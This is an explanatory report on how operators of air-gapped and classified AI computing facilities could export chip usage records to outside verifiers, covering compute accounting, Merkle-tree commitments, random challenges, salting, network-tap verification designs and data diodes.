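# Exporting compliance logs from air-gapped and classified computing facilities

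## What are usage records, and why are they hard to get out of an isolated facility?

AI chips are specialised processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies and governments use to train and run large AI models. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips for months, so several proposals for governing AI focus on the chips, either by capping the computation that may go into one model or by restricting who may use the hardware. Enforcing such rules requires usage records, each of which states what a chip or a cluster of chips did in a given interval. The operator, which runs the facility and wants to protect its secrets, produces the records. They must then reach the verifier, an outside body entitled to check them.

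Exporting usage records from an ordinary commercial data centre is mostly a software problem, since a program can send a file over the internet every hour. It is harder when the operator has cut the facility off from outside networks, and harder still when a government has classified the work inside.

### What the records contain and who would want them

The simplest useful record gives a chip's serial number, a time period and the number of hours the chip ran in that period. A more detailed record adds the number of operations and the type of workload, mainly whether the chip was training a model or running a finished one (inference). At the most detailed end, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis, so that a verifier could test the operator's claims without obtaining its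 models or data.

A usage record describes what chips were used for, so it differs from an inventory of the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which each state would file a register of its chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers at least every 90 days. A separate article covers how the chips are used. Its possible methods include having operators declare their workloads and having the treaty's technical body arrange for some of those workloads to be rerun to check the declarations.

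Verifiers mostly use usage records for arithmetic, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls compute accounting. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier confirms as much of it as possible, and the operator then argues that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a violation. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computation) and monitor runs above 10^22. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s at half their peak speed reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. That is about 2,800 chip-hours, so a run at the 10^24 limit needs about 280,000. An operator who can account for all but 100,000 chip-hours has shown that the site did not host such a run on its own.

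Developers can split a training run across several sites, and Scher and Thiergart expect anyone cheating on a treaty to do so. The verifier therefore has to add up the gaps in the records from every site, and one large facility without records can spoil the total even if every other site has them. Usage records also cover only the sites that a verifier knows about. Finding hidden data centres requires other sources, such as intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

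Three kinds of body might demand the records. A domestic regulator could use them to check that a company stayed under a training limit or met its security obligations. An export-control authority could use them to check that chips sold to one customer were not running work for another, and Baker and colleagues suggest that verifying how chips are used might replace some country-wide export bans. A treaty body would use them to check for unauthorised training runs. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, think that inspectors at a data centre probably could not detect such runs without chips that keep activity logs.

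How much a usage record must contain depends on the form of the rule. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of enforcement mechanisms, distinguishes thresholds on total computation (FLOP) from thresholds on processing speed (FLOP per second). Enforcing a threshold on total computation requires a running count, while a threshold on speed might require little more than a list of chips and how they connect.

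### Whether any rule already requires them

The closest existing measures that deal with the chips themselves seem to be US export controls, which cover where chips go and who rents them. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, released an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries. The unit combines a chip's peak speed with the bit length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch,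 puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. The rule takes effect on publication in the Federal Register, which was expected on 19 November, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

The rule requires suppliers to obtain information about a data centre's customers, and exporters who ship without a licence to US-headquartered recipients in five newly added countries must report to BIS every month, but Katten mentions no duty to log what the chips compute. The closest requirement comes from an exception for systems that recommend products or posts, under which the supplier must give BIS the customer's identity and the processing performance provided. That figure measures capacity, so it would be the same whether the customer used all of the capacity or none of it. Katten recommends that data centres track the compute they allocate to each customer group, but only as prudent practice.

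An earlier rule also focuses on identity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a final rule from January on chip exports to China, includes a condition that the recipient screen its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

Other rules cover the electricity that computing uses, and some are already law. California adopted a package of seven laws in September 2026 that requires data centres to disclose their energy and water use, according to Darth Sahara's (2026) report for the Russian technology site iXBT, *Калифорния обязала дата-центры раскрыть энергопотребление и расход воды*. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a bill in the US Congress that would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to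 report their environmental footprint every year. Energy figures can serve as a rough check on computation, though Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. A Malaysian minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties in Washington were pressing for stricter chip controls in the year-end defence bill, so the rules may soon change.

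Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. There is also a technical obstacle. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) pointed out that much of the technology for proving what a data centre runs already exists as separate pieces, but that no government can mandate it until someone writes precise standards.

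Such a duty may still exist somewhere. BIS reviews licences case by case and may attach conditions that outsiders never see, and a defence ministry can demand any logs it wants from its own contractors. But the published measures do not come close to requiring an isolated facility to send usage records to an outside body.

### Air gaps, private networks and classified networks

A facility is air-gapped when no network path connects its systems to outside networks. People still carry data across the gap by hand, if only to install software updates.

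Operators sometimes use "air gap" more loosely, for a private network that connects to the outside through a firewall (a device or program that blocks whatever traffic its rules forbid). An administrator can let usage records out of such a network by adding one permitted destination to the firewall's rules, but an attacker can exploit the same connection through a mistaken rule, a stolen password or a flaw in the firewall itself. A true air gap has no such connection, so both compliance officers and attackers need someone to bring in a cable, a radio or a storage device.

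Classification is separate from air-gapping. The United States sorts secret information into three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to how much damage its disclosure would do to national security, and other countries have similar levels. To see classified information, a person needs a clearance for its level and a work-related need for that particular information. Governments run separate networks for separate levels. Some of these networks span continents, so a classified computer may be connected to thousands of others and still have no route to the internet. A chemical plant can also put an air gap around its control systems without holding any classified documents.

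When data moves between two networks, security staff call the more sensitive one the high side and the less sensitive one the low side. A Secret network is therefore the high side relative to the internet but the low side relative to a Top Secret network.

A usage record generated on a classified network starts out with the sensitivity of that network. Even if it holds only a chip number and a count of hours, staff must handle it as classified until someone with the authority to do so decides otherwise. A verifier who wants only the hours therefore still needs that decision, which follows a release review (an examination of data, by people or software, before it may leave a classified network).

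### Keeping secrets in and keeping attacks out

Operators isolate computers for two reasons, and exporting a log threatens each in a different way. The first is to keep secrets from getting out. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula formalized this for the US Air Force in the 1970s. Their model gives every user, program and file a level. A program may read only files at or below its own level and write only to files at or above it, so information never moves to a lower level. Exporting a usage record from a classified cluster to an outside verifier would move information to a lower level, which the model forbids. Systems that follow the model allow such exports by trusting certain programs or people to break the rule, so every export is an exception that somebody has to approve.

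Exporting even routine data can reveal military plans without anything entering the facility or anyone breaking in. Suppose a military cluster exports only its daily chip-hours, and the count doubles three days before an operation. After this has happened twice, a foreign analyst with access to the records can treat the next doubling as a warning of another operation.

The other reason for isolation is to protect integrity by keeping out commands and malware. Kenneth Biba's model, also from the 1970s, reverses the Bell-LaPadula rules. It ranks programs and files by how far they can be trusted, and a program may not read anything less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy. Under this model, sending a log out is harmless, and the threat comes from whatever is sent back in.

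Sending usage records over an ordinary internet connection can expose a facility to attack, even if the records are not secret. Suppose an unclassified cluster helps to run a power grid, and its operator is willing to publish its chip-hours. When the cluster sends them, the receiving computer answers with acknowledgements, which software inside the facility has to process. An attacker who controls the receiving computer can send a malformed reply, exploit a flaw in that software and work toward the grid controls. This would be much worse for the operator than a leak.

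A protection can therefore work very well for one of these operators and be nearly useless to the other. Hardware that physically cannot carry data inward addresses the grid operator's worry, but it does not help the military operator, because the revealing chip-hour figures still go out. Strict review of every outgoing file helps the military operator but does not stop a malformed reply from coming in. A classified AI facility usually faces both risks.

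### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called a digest. The common hash function SHA-256 produces a digest of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, changing one digit in the file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a digest. An operator can therefore give a verifier the digest now and keep the file on site. If the verifier later demands the file, hashing it will reveal any alteration. A digest used this way is called a commitment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the idea to a whole data centre. The verifier hashes and timestamps all traffic on the data centre's outside connection, and the operator must be able to show later that its declared workloads match.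 An air-gapped site has no such connection to tap, but its operator can still hash log files, and can cover millions of them with one digest by using a structure called a Merkle tree. If a file has few possible contents, however, someone who has the digest can work out the file by trying them all. For example, a record of the whole hours run in one day has only 25 possible values, so anyone can hash all 25 and see which one matches. To prevent this, the operator has to mix a long secret random number into the record before hashing it.

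A digital signature ties a record to whoever made it. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key; only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. This suits an isolated facility because a record may pass through a reviewer, a courier and a clerk before it reaches the verifier, and a valid signature shows that none of them altered it. It does not show that the record was true or that the set of records is complete. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, notes that encrypted data in general can be protected against tampering and still have omissions. A signature made with a key the operator holds only commits the operator to a claim, whereas one made with a key held in the chip gives the verifier evidence from the hardware itself, provided that nobody has extracted the key. Scher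 and Thiergart report that H100s contain such a key, but doubt that existing chips would withstand a capable state with physical access to them.

### Whether classified facilities belong in the scheme at all

One way to avoid these difficulties is to exempt classified computing. Harack and colleagues discuss "initial exemptions", which would let a state shield a limited number of sites or workloads from some kinds of scrutiny, perhaps with limits that tighten over the years. The best argument for exemptions is political, since militaries and intelligence agencies may refuse any monitoring, and an agreement with exemptions may be the only one available. The number and size of the exemptions would also hint at how much of a state's computing goes to military AI. But exemptions would leave gaps in compute accounting, and at the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, a thousand exempt H100s could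 finish a training run of the banned size in under twelve days. Exemptions would have to be very small, or the verifier would have to accept not knowing whether such a run had taken place.

A second approach is to keep AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities, so that the conflict seldom arises. Scher and Thiergart list a rule to this effect, because inspections there risk exposing secrets unrelated to AI, and they rate its feasibility as high, within one to two years. Harack and colleagues add the best argument for it, which is that an inspector learns very little from walking past a rack of AI chips but may learn a lot from walking past an advanced weapon. A monitored AI site located away from sensitive military work can therefore admit inspectors with little risk. This looks right for new construction but does less for existing sites. It cannot help where the computation itself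 is secret, since a log of a classified workload reveals just as much wherever the building is.

The remaining option is to include classified facilities under special procedures. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows more automated monitoring at sensitive sites, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security around their visits. They reason that a military data centre may have a great deal of computing power and do no AI work, but other states still need grounds for believing that. Harack and colleagues also plan for the pessimistic case, in which armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret purposes and a treaty has to cover even those. They describe a delay between the computation and its verification, which would make a leaked record somewhat less useful, since chip-hours that reveal next week's operation matter less a year later. The drawback is that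 governments without secret data centres may resent lighter treatment for those that have them, and Scher and colleagues admit that this could hurt the agreement.

A state could combine these positions by building its new AI data centres away from its bases, accepting special procedures at the older sites and keeping a small, shrinking exemption for the rest. But any classified site that stays in the scheme, and every air-gapped unclassified site, needs a way to get its records out.

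There are four main candidates for getting records out. A data diode is a link whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. It is usually a standing link, meaning that it is permanently installed and sends records out without a human decision each time. With vetted removable media, staff copy the records to a disc or drive, put it through a release review and carry it out. A printed digest is a commitment on a sheet of paper, short enough for a person to read in full before it leaves and for someone outside to type in. In an escorted download, an inspector comes to the site and copies the records while accompanied by the operator's staff. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection in general as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

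## How little information has to leave?

An operator could answer a demand for usage records by exporting every record, only totals that both sides have agreed on, or only a digest, keeping the records themselves in the facility.

Suppose a cluster has 10,000 AI chips, and each chip writes a 200-byte usage record every 10 minutes with its serial number, the interval, the minutes it was busy and the type of workload it ran. Each chip would produce 144 records a day, and the whole cluster 1.44 million, or 288 MB. Daily totals would fit on one line, and a SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes however much data it covers.

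Reviewing the records is a bigger obstacle than their volume. The 288 MB fits on a single CD, but nobody can read 1.44 million records before releasing them, and any of them might contain something the operator did not mean to reveal.

### What a verifier can conclude from each export

Full records let the verifier add up hours itself, by chip or by day, check that every registered chip appears, and look for thousands of chips that start and stop together, which may indicate a large training run. The verifier can also use the records a year later to answer a question nobody thought of at the time. The same records would be just as useful to a foreign intelligence service, because they would show how many chips each job used, how often hardware failed and which workloads grew before an operation.

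*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes receipts that AI chips could produce about their workloads. It treats handing over the raw receipts as a fallback for claims that software on the device cannot check automatically. It also suggests a compromise in which the verifier's representative reads the data in a controlled environment and leaves with only what they can remember.

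Agreed totals reveal much less. For the hypothetical cluster, a daily total might split the available 240,000 chip-hours into training, inference and idle time, which is enough to check some rules. If the chips are H100s, a training run at the draft treaty's limit would take about 280,000 chip-hours, or 28 hours on the entire cluster. If the operator truthfully reported 4,000 chip-hours of training in March, that would rule out such a run there that month. But the verifier cannot see how the operator arrived at the figure or use it to answer a different question.

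In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, Cankaya expects totals to be insufficient against covert AI development. His sample rules include a ban on deploying unapproved models and a blacklist of uses, and a count of operations reveals little about compliance with either. His view seems right for those rules but is less persuasive for a plain cap on computation, where the rule limits the total itself and the remaining problem is whether to believe the reported figure. Totals can also reveal military activity, as the doubling of chip-hours before an operation showed. Quarterly reporting would blur a three-day surge, but it would also give the verifier later warning.

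A digest alone shows the verifier only that the operator had fixed some set of data by the day the digest arrived. It does not show how long the chips ran, or even that the data are usage records, since the operator could have hashed any files. Its value depends on what the operator must later reveal. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that the prover (here the operator) can later "open" a commitment at chosen positions, which means revealing the data there and proving that they were part of what the operator committed to.

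### Merkle trees

Hashing all 288 MB as one file would make a valid commitment, but the operator would have to produce the whole file to prove a single record. A Merkle tree lets the operator prove one record without producing the whole file.

Suppose the operator has four records, A, B, C and D, and hashes each one. It then joins the digests of A and B and hashes the pair, does the same for C and D, and hashes those two results together. The final digest, called the root, depends on all four records. To prove later that C was among them, the operator shows C, the digest of D, and the joint digest of A and B. The verifier hashes C, joins the result to D's digest and hashes again, then joins that to the digest for A and B and hashes again. The result should equal the root, but it won't if anyone has changed even one character of C.

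Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to a proof. Twenty levels of pairing cover up to 1,048,576 records, fewer than the hypothetical cluster produces in a day, and 21 levels cover up to 2,097,152. A proof for one record therefore needs 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

The operator exports the root in a daily 112-byte statement containing the 32-byte root, a 64-byte digital signature, an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte date. The counter goes up by one each day, so a missing statement leaves a gap in the count. A year of statements comes to 41 kB, compared with 105 GB of records. The date should be a plain calendar date, because the last digits of a precise time could carry a hidden message. For the same reason, the hashing devices in Cankaya's design send no timestamps, and each side instead records when the hashes arrive.

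It helps if both sides agree on the layout of the tree in advance, assigning each position to a specific chip and interval. The operator then cannot leave out an awkward record unnoticed, because its position would be empty or hold something else.

An operator could also combine a digest with a total. In a Merkle sum tree, which some cryptocurrency exchanges have used to prove what they owe their customers, every digest comes with a number, and each number is the sum of the two below it. If the numbers are training hours, the root includes the cluster's total. An operator that understates the total has to break the addition somewhere, and the proof for every record beneath the break will fail. Since no record can hold negative hours, hiding a large amount of training this way makes the proofs fail for a correspondingly large number of records. The numbers add 8 bytes per hash. For a rule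 that caps computation, this looks like the best option, since the verifier gets a usable total and a way to check the addition.

### Committing first, answering challenges later

The full procedure, often called commit-then-challenge, would work as follows in the hypothetical cluster.

1. The chips write their records during the day. After midnight the operator's software builds the tree and signs the root, counter and date.
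2. The operator exports the 112-byte statement and keeps the records.
3. Once the statement has arrived, the verifier picks positions at random, for example 3,200 of the 1.44 million, and sends the list in.
4. The operator retrieves those records and the 21 hashes that go with each. At 872 bytes apiece, 3,200 of them come to 2.8 MB.
5. Inside the facility, an inspector or a computer that the verifier trusts recomputes the root from each record and compares it with the exported statement.
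6. The same checker compares what each record claims with other evidence about what the chip was doing.
7. The result leaves the facility, and the records stay.

The operator has to commit to its records before the verifier chooses which ones to check. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for auditing outsourced AI training, explicitly assumes that the provider finishes training and posts its commitments before anyone selects the intervals to check. An operator that knew the selection beforehand could keep accurate records for those intervals and invent the rest.

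Both sides can compute all 3,200 positions from one 32-byte random number, which a person could carry in on a slip of paper. But if the verifier alone chose the number, it could try several hundred numbers until one produced a list that included a record it was curious about. A coin-flip protocol prevents this. Each side commits to a random value, then both reveal their values and combine them, so neither controls the outcome. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses such a protocol to fill in the free fields of network packets, and the protocol should work equally well for picking records.

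### How many records to check

Let p be the share of records that the operator has misreported. One random challenge misses them with probability 1 − p. If the challenges are independent, k of them all miss with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one hits a misreported record with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives an example in which 3,200 challenges detect misreporting of 0.1% with 96% confidence. This figure is correct, since the chance that every challenge misses the misreporting is 0.999 to the power of 3,200, or about 0.041, and the chance of detecting it is therefore about 0.959. Checking 3,200 records without repeats gives almost the same figure.

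For the same share, a verifier needs as many challenges for a million chips as for ten thousand, because the formula does not include the size of the cluster. The first two columns below come from Cankaya's table, and the third converts the share into chip-hours for the hypothetical cluster.

| Records checked | Misreported share caught with 95% probability | Chip-hours per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 7,080 |
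| 300 | 0.99% | about 2,400 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 720 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 240 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 72 |

The number of challenges needed depends on what the operator might want to hide. A training run at the 10^24 limit would occupy about 280,000 chip-hours, or 1.68 million records. If the operator spread it evenly over a year and labelled all of it as inference, it would falsify 0.32% of the year's 526 million records. About 940 random challenges over the year, or fewer than three a day, would then have a 95% chance of hitting at least one false record.

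A detection probability below 95% may be enough. Cankaya borrows from cryptography the idea of a covert adversary, a cheater who very much wants to avoid being caught. Such a cheater holds back once the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. A state with a lot to lose from exposure might therefore hesitate at odds well below 95%, but a state that is ready to leave the treaty anyway would not. The sampling formula doesn't account for this difference.

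The formula also depends on several assumptions, and an operator will exploit the weakest one. The positions must be chosen randomly and unpredictably. The operator has to keep every record, and the verifier has to count any missing record as a failure, since otherwise a cheater would delete the incriminating ones. *OVIG* likewise requires the provider to keep its evidence available.

Above all, the set of records has to be complete. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) notes that logs built on Merkle trees let readers detect tampering with the recorded history, but the surrounding system has to ensure that all relevant events are recorded. A fixed layout deals with gaps among the 10,000 registered chips, but records from an unregistered rack in the next room would never enter the tree, however many challenges the verifier issued.

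The formula also assumes that the checker recognises a false record when examining it. If the checker only recomputes the root, a record that was false from the start will pass, and p in the formula is zero however much the operator has lied. The 940 challenges in the example are useful only if step 6 of the procedure can distinguish training from inference.

### Guessing what a digest hides

The hypothetical cluster's records are nearly as easy to guess from their digests as the daily hours in the earlier example. The verifier already knows each chip's serial number and the time of each interval. If the rest of the record is a whole number of busy minutes and one of three workload types, there are only about 30 possibilities, and a laptop can hash them all in well under a millisecond.

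The exported root can reveal what the cluster did even if the individual digests stay on site. If the whole cluster sits idle for a day, every record is predictable, so the verifier can build all 1.44 million of them, compute the root and check whether it matches the exported one. The same method works for a day when every chip ran the same workload at full load. A military operator may want to hide either kind of day.

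Proofs leak in a similar way. The proof for record C contains the digest of its neighbour D, so if D has only 30 possible values, the checker can work out D's value. A verifier that opened 3,200 records would learn the values of close to 6,400. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes an opening as revealing the value at one position without revealing the other entries, but this does not hold when a neighbouring entry has so few possible values.

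The secret random number mentioned earlier, called a salt, prevents all of this. With a 16-byte salt, someone trying to guess the record has to test each guess with about 3.4 × 10^38 possible salts. A chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second, a rate that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* takes from Bitcoin mining, computes only 5.2 × 10^20 in a month. Every record needs its own salt because opening a record reveals its salt, and a shared salt would then leave the other records open to guessing. For the hypothetical cluster, the salts add 23 MB a day to what the operator stores and nothing to the 112 bytes that leave. They give the operator no new way to cheat, since swapping in a different record would still require finding two inputs with the same digest.

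*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* discusses the same attack on hashes of chatbot output and proposes other defences. If each hash covered a single token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of 200,000, a lookup table would reveal the token immediately. One fast chip might recover even seven tokens of meaningful text in a month, so the paper suggests putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many messages together. It also notes that unpredictable details such as timestamps already make guessing harder. Longer inputs help with text because text varies, but they don't help much with usage records. A thousand records from idle chips are as easy to guess as one, so a salt is safer here.

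### Showing that the records were true when written

A digest shows only that nobody has changed a record since it was hashed. If the operator's software writes a false value and then hashes it, every later proof will succeed. Evidence that the record was true has to come from something the operator does not control, or at least could not have made consistent with the false value.

Signatures from a key inside the chip are one possibility, with the weaknesses already described. Baker and colleagues list several others. Network taps could intercept the data that chips exchange, for comparison with the declared workloads. Computers that both sides have physically secured could rerun some of those workloads. Power meters and similar sensors could give an estimate of the total computation, which the declared workloads should add up to. Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage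 would supply evidence that does not depend on electronics. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

Some of this evidence, such as power readings, may be coarse. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets a target of at most 10% error in estimating computation from the power use of H100s. Ten percent of the hypothetical cluster's capacity is 24,000 chip-hours a day, so an operator that could exploit the whole margin would finish a run at the 10^24 limit in about 12 days. Checking 3,000 records a day against power data alone would not achieve the 0.1% in the table. Power readings would reveal that a cluster reported as idle was running, but the verifier needs evidence about the computation itself to tell training from inference.

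### Cankaya's two designs

Two 2026 papers by Naci Cankaya, one of them with co-authors, try to get this evidence from network traffic. In both, network taps copy everything that passes between a group of AI chips and the outside, hash it and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator stores the traffic. A passive splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the operator the same light that the verifier receives, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else has left. Because the traffic is a by-product of the work, inventing traffic that fits a false account is much harder than falsifying a usage record, which is the operator's own account of what happened.

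The papers differ on where to examine the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes sending the challenged data to a separate verification facility, but treats how that facility would work as out of scope. Cankaya's working paper proposes examining the data inside the operator's own facility, so that confidential data never leaves, "not even in encrypted form". This is a large advantage for a classified site, because sending the underlying data to another building would itself be an export that needs approval.

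The working paper also suits an air-gapped site better because it allows taps around pods of a few hundred chips, whereas the other paper concentrates on the data centre's outside connection. Even an isolated cluster has internal links that carry requests in and answers out. Tapping pods works best for inference. A large training run spreads over many pods, so monitoring it requires drawing the boundary around the whole cluster or tapping the much faster links between chips.

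Evaluation begins when the verifier sends a challenge over a one-way link into the facility. The operator supplies the traffic that matches the challenged hashes, its own list of which hashes belong to which job, and the settings needed to repeat the computation. These data go to at least three small clusters behind their own air gap, including one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the hashes, reruns the computation and screens it against the agreed rules. Nothing leaves until their results agree. If they find no problem, the disclosure can be as short as the list of challenged hashes.

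According to Cankaya, the operator fails the challenge outright if it cannot produce the data or if the data do not match the hash. If the rerun gives a different output, someone has to investigate whether the operator lied about the settings or the equipment is at fault. Disagreement among the clusters also triggers an investigation. A malicious machine could force disagreements to leak one bit (a single yes or no) each time, so the parties would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate.

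An exact rerun requires the operator to log the model's weights, the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. A classified operator may object because machines under the verifier's control would handle its most sensitive data. Cankaya accepts that leaking even a few bits from the room that holds these machines could matter. He replies that the room may hold as few as three racks, which makes it practical to guard with extreme caution. He also points to arms control, where a system called CIVET analyses radiation readings from a nuclear warhead and shows inspectors only a go or no-go result.

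Zero-knowledge proofs might one day make the guarded room unnecessary. Such a proof convinces the verifier that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing the data used. These proofs still take a lot of computation. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists a system for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) in which the proof takes roughly a thousand times as long as the training step it covers. Proving only a sample of requests reduces the computation needed. Cankaya calculates that 100 proving chips in a fleet of 200,000 could show, with 95% confidence, that no more than 0.028% of a day's requests broke the rules. Proving only that committed usage records add up to a stated total involves no neural network, so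 it should take far less computation, but it would not show whether the records were true.

Both designs assume a link that continuously carries hashes out, and protecting that link is a separate problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives a deliberately pessimistic upper bound of 200 petabytes of hashes a year for a data centre with 100,000 chips, assuming one hash for every token. Scaled down to 10,000 chips, that is about 55 terabytes a day, which is far too much to carry out of an air-gapped site by hand. Hashing larger blocks of traffic reduces the total, but the operator then has to rerun more work for each challenge. A Merkle tree avoids this tradeoff because the taps could store their hashes on site and export a signed root once a day. Cankaya mentions signed roots only as an optional protection against an operator that drops hashes before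 they reach the verifier, but they look essential for an isolated facility.

### Whether anyone has built this

The hashing and tree-building are routine. Web browsers already rely on public logs built on Merkle trees to catch wrongly issued security certificates, and an ordinary server can hash 1.44 million short records in seconds. An operator could start exporting 112-byte statements with existing software.

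Both of Cankaya's papers present designs, rather than working systems, for checking whether the records are true. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* reports a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits per second. It argues that commercial devices already do most of the individual jobs at full speed, but that empirical validation "is still required". Cankaya calls the working paper a draft of his current best idea and lists the missing parts. As far as he knows, nobody has built a fixed-function hardware version of the component that strips hidden signals from traffic, though a treaty would probably require one. He also leaves open how to install the taps securely and how to power them.

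Two companies are working on pilots, which only the companies themselves have described. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a system with network taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200s, and is working separately on hashing packets. Lucid Computing plans an 18-month test on 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute in Europe. Its equipment would issue signed receipts, each chained to the one before, but would commit to measurements of network activity instead of the traffic contents that Cankaya wants to preserve. The institute would design its own attacks on the system and publish the results even if they were bad. Lucid says this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has solved scaling from two servers to a hundred thousand chips. It also reports Amodo's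 assessment that, across the field, work on the security of the recomputation servers, the reporting of results and the physical protection of the site is behind schedule, and attack testing of recomputation has not begun.

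## How does a data diode send records out while letting nothing in?

A data diode is the only one of the four candidates that can deliver records every night without anyone carrying them. A facility that installs one no longer strictly has an air gap, because a network path leads out of it, but outsiders still have no path in.

*Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes two main groups of data diode users. Military and intelligence agencies put diodes between networks of different classification, for instance to let data into a secret network and nothing out. Nuclear plants use diodes to prevent interference, pointing them the other way so that readings can leave the plant but commands cannot enter. An outbound diode for usage records points the same way as the nuclear one, so plant practice is the closest precedent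 even when the cluster is classified.

### The hardware

Most diodes use optical fibre. In an ordinary fibre link, each end has a transmitter, which turns electrical signals into pulses of light, and a receiver, which turns the pulses back into electrical signals. Two strands of glass run between the ends, one for each direction. A diode has one strand, with only a transmitter at the end inside the facility and only a receiver at the end outside. An attacker who takes complete control of the outside computer still cannot send a signal into the fibre, because that end has no transmitter.

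An attacker who exploits a flaw in a firewall may be able to rewrite its rules remotely, but reversing a diode requires physical access to the equipment.

Some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000. Story and den Besten built a diode from parts that cost about $70 on Amazon in spring 2025. They used two media converters, which turn the signals on a copper network cable into light, and a splitter, a passive component that divides the light from one fibre between two others. The splitter sends half of the light from the sending converter to the receiving converter and the other half back to the sending converter's own receive port. Without this loop, the automatic procedure that sets up an Ethernet connection fails and no data flows. They covered the receiving converter's transmit port with electrical tape.

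This version is easier to undo than a purpose-built one. The receiving converter still contains a working transmitter, so someone who peeled off the tape and rearranged the fibres could turn the diode into a two-way link. Locking the cabinet and regularly inspecting the fibres would remove most of that risk, but hardware without the transmitter is safer.

Buyers can also look for products evaluated under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories test security products against stated claims. Defendable Technologies' *Security Target* for its optical diode claims that no data can pass in reverse, "either explicitly or covertly". A security target sets out what the laboratory should evaluate, so the evaluation still has to confirm the claim. New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) recommends higher-assurance diodes for more highly classified networks.

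### One file's journey across the link

Suppose the hypothetical cluster exports all of its usage records, so that 288 MB has to cross the diode each night.

An ordinary file transfer depends on replies. Under TCP, the protocol behind most internet traffic, the two computers first exchange messages to open a connection. The receiver then acknowledges the data as it arrives, and the sender resends anything that goes unacknowledged. Over a diode, the sender's first message would get no reply, so the transfer would never start. A diode therefore has a computer on each side, called a proxy, that uses ordinary protocols with its own network and a one-way protocol across the link.

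Shortly after midnight, the cluster's log server sends the file to the sending proxy over TCP. The proxy acknowledges it, so the log server needs no special software. However, the acknowledgement confirms only that the file reached the proxy, so the log server will record a successful transfer even if the fibre is unplugged. Some products build the proxy's function into the diode. SERDP-ESTCP, a pair of US Defense Department environmental technology programmes, tested a low-cost diode whose processors communicate with the protected equipment in common protocols and pass the data to a site network or cloud service.

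The sending proxy computes a SHA-256 digest of the file and splits the file into packets, the separately addressed blocks that networks carry. It sends them using UDP, a simpler protocol that requires no replies. If the packets are the largest UDP allows, the file needs about 4,400 of them, and each can hold about 330 usage records. In pydiode, the program that Story and den Besten wrote, every packet starts with a seven-byte header that identifies the packet's group, the number of packets in the group, the packet's position and the length of its contents.

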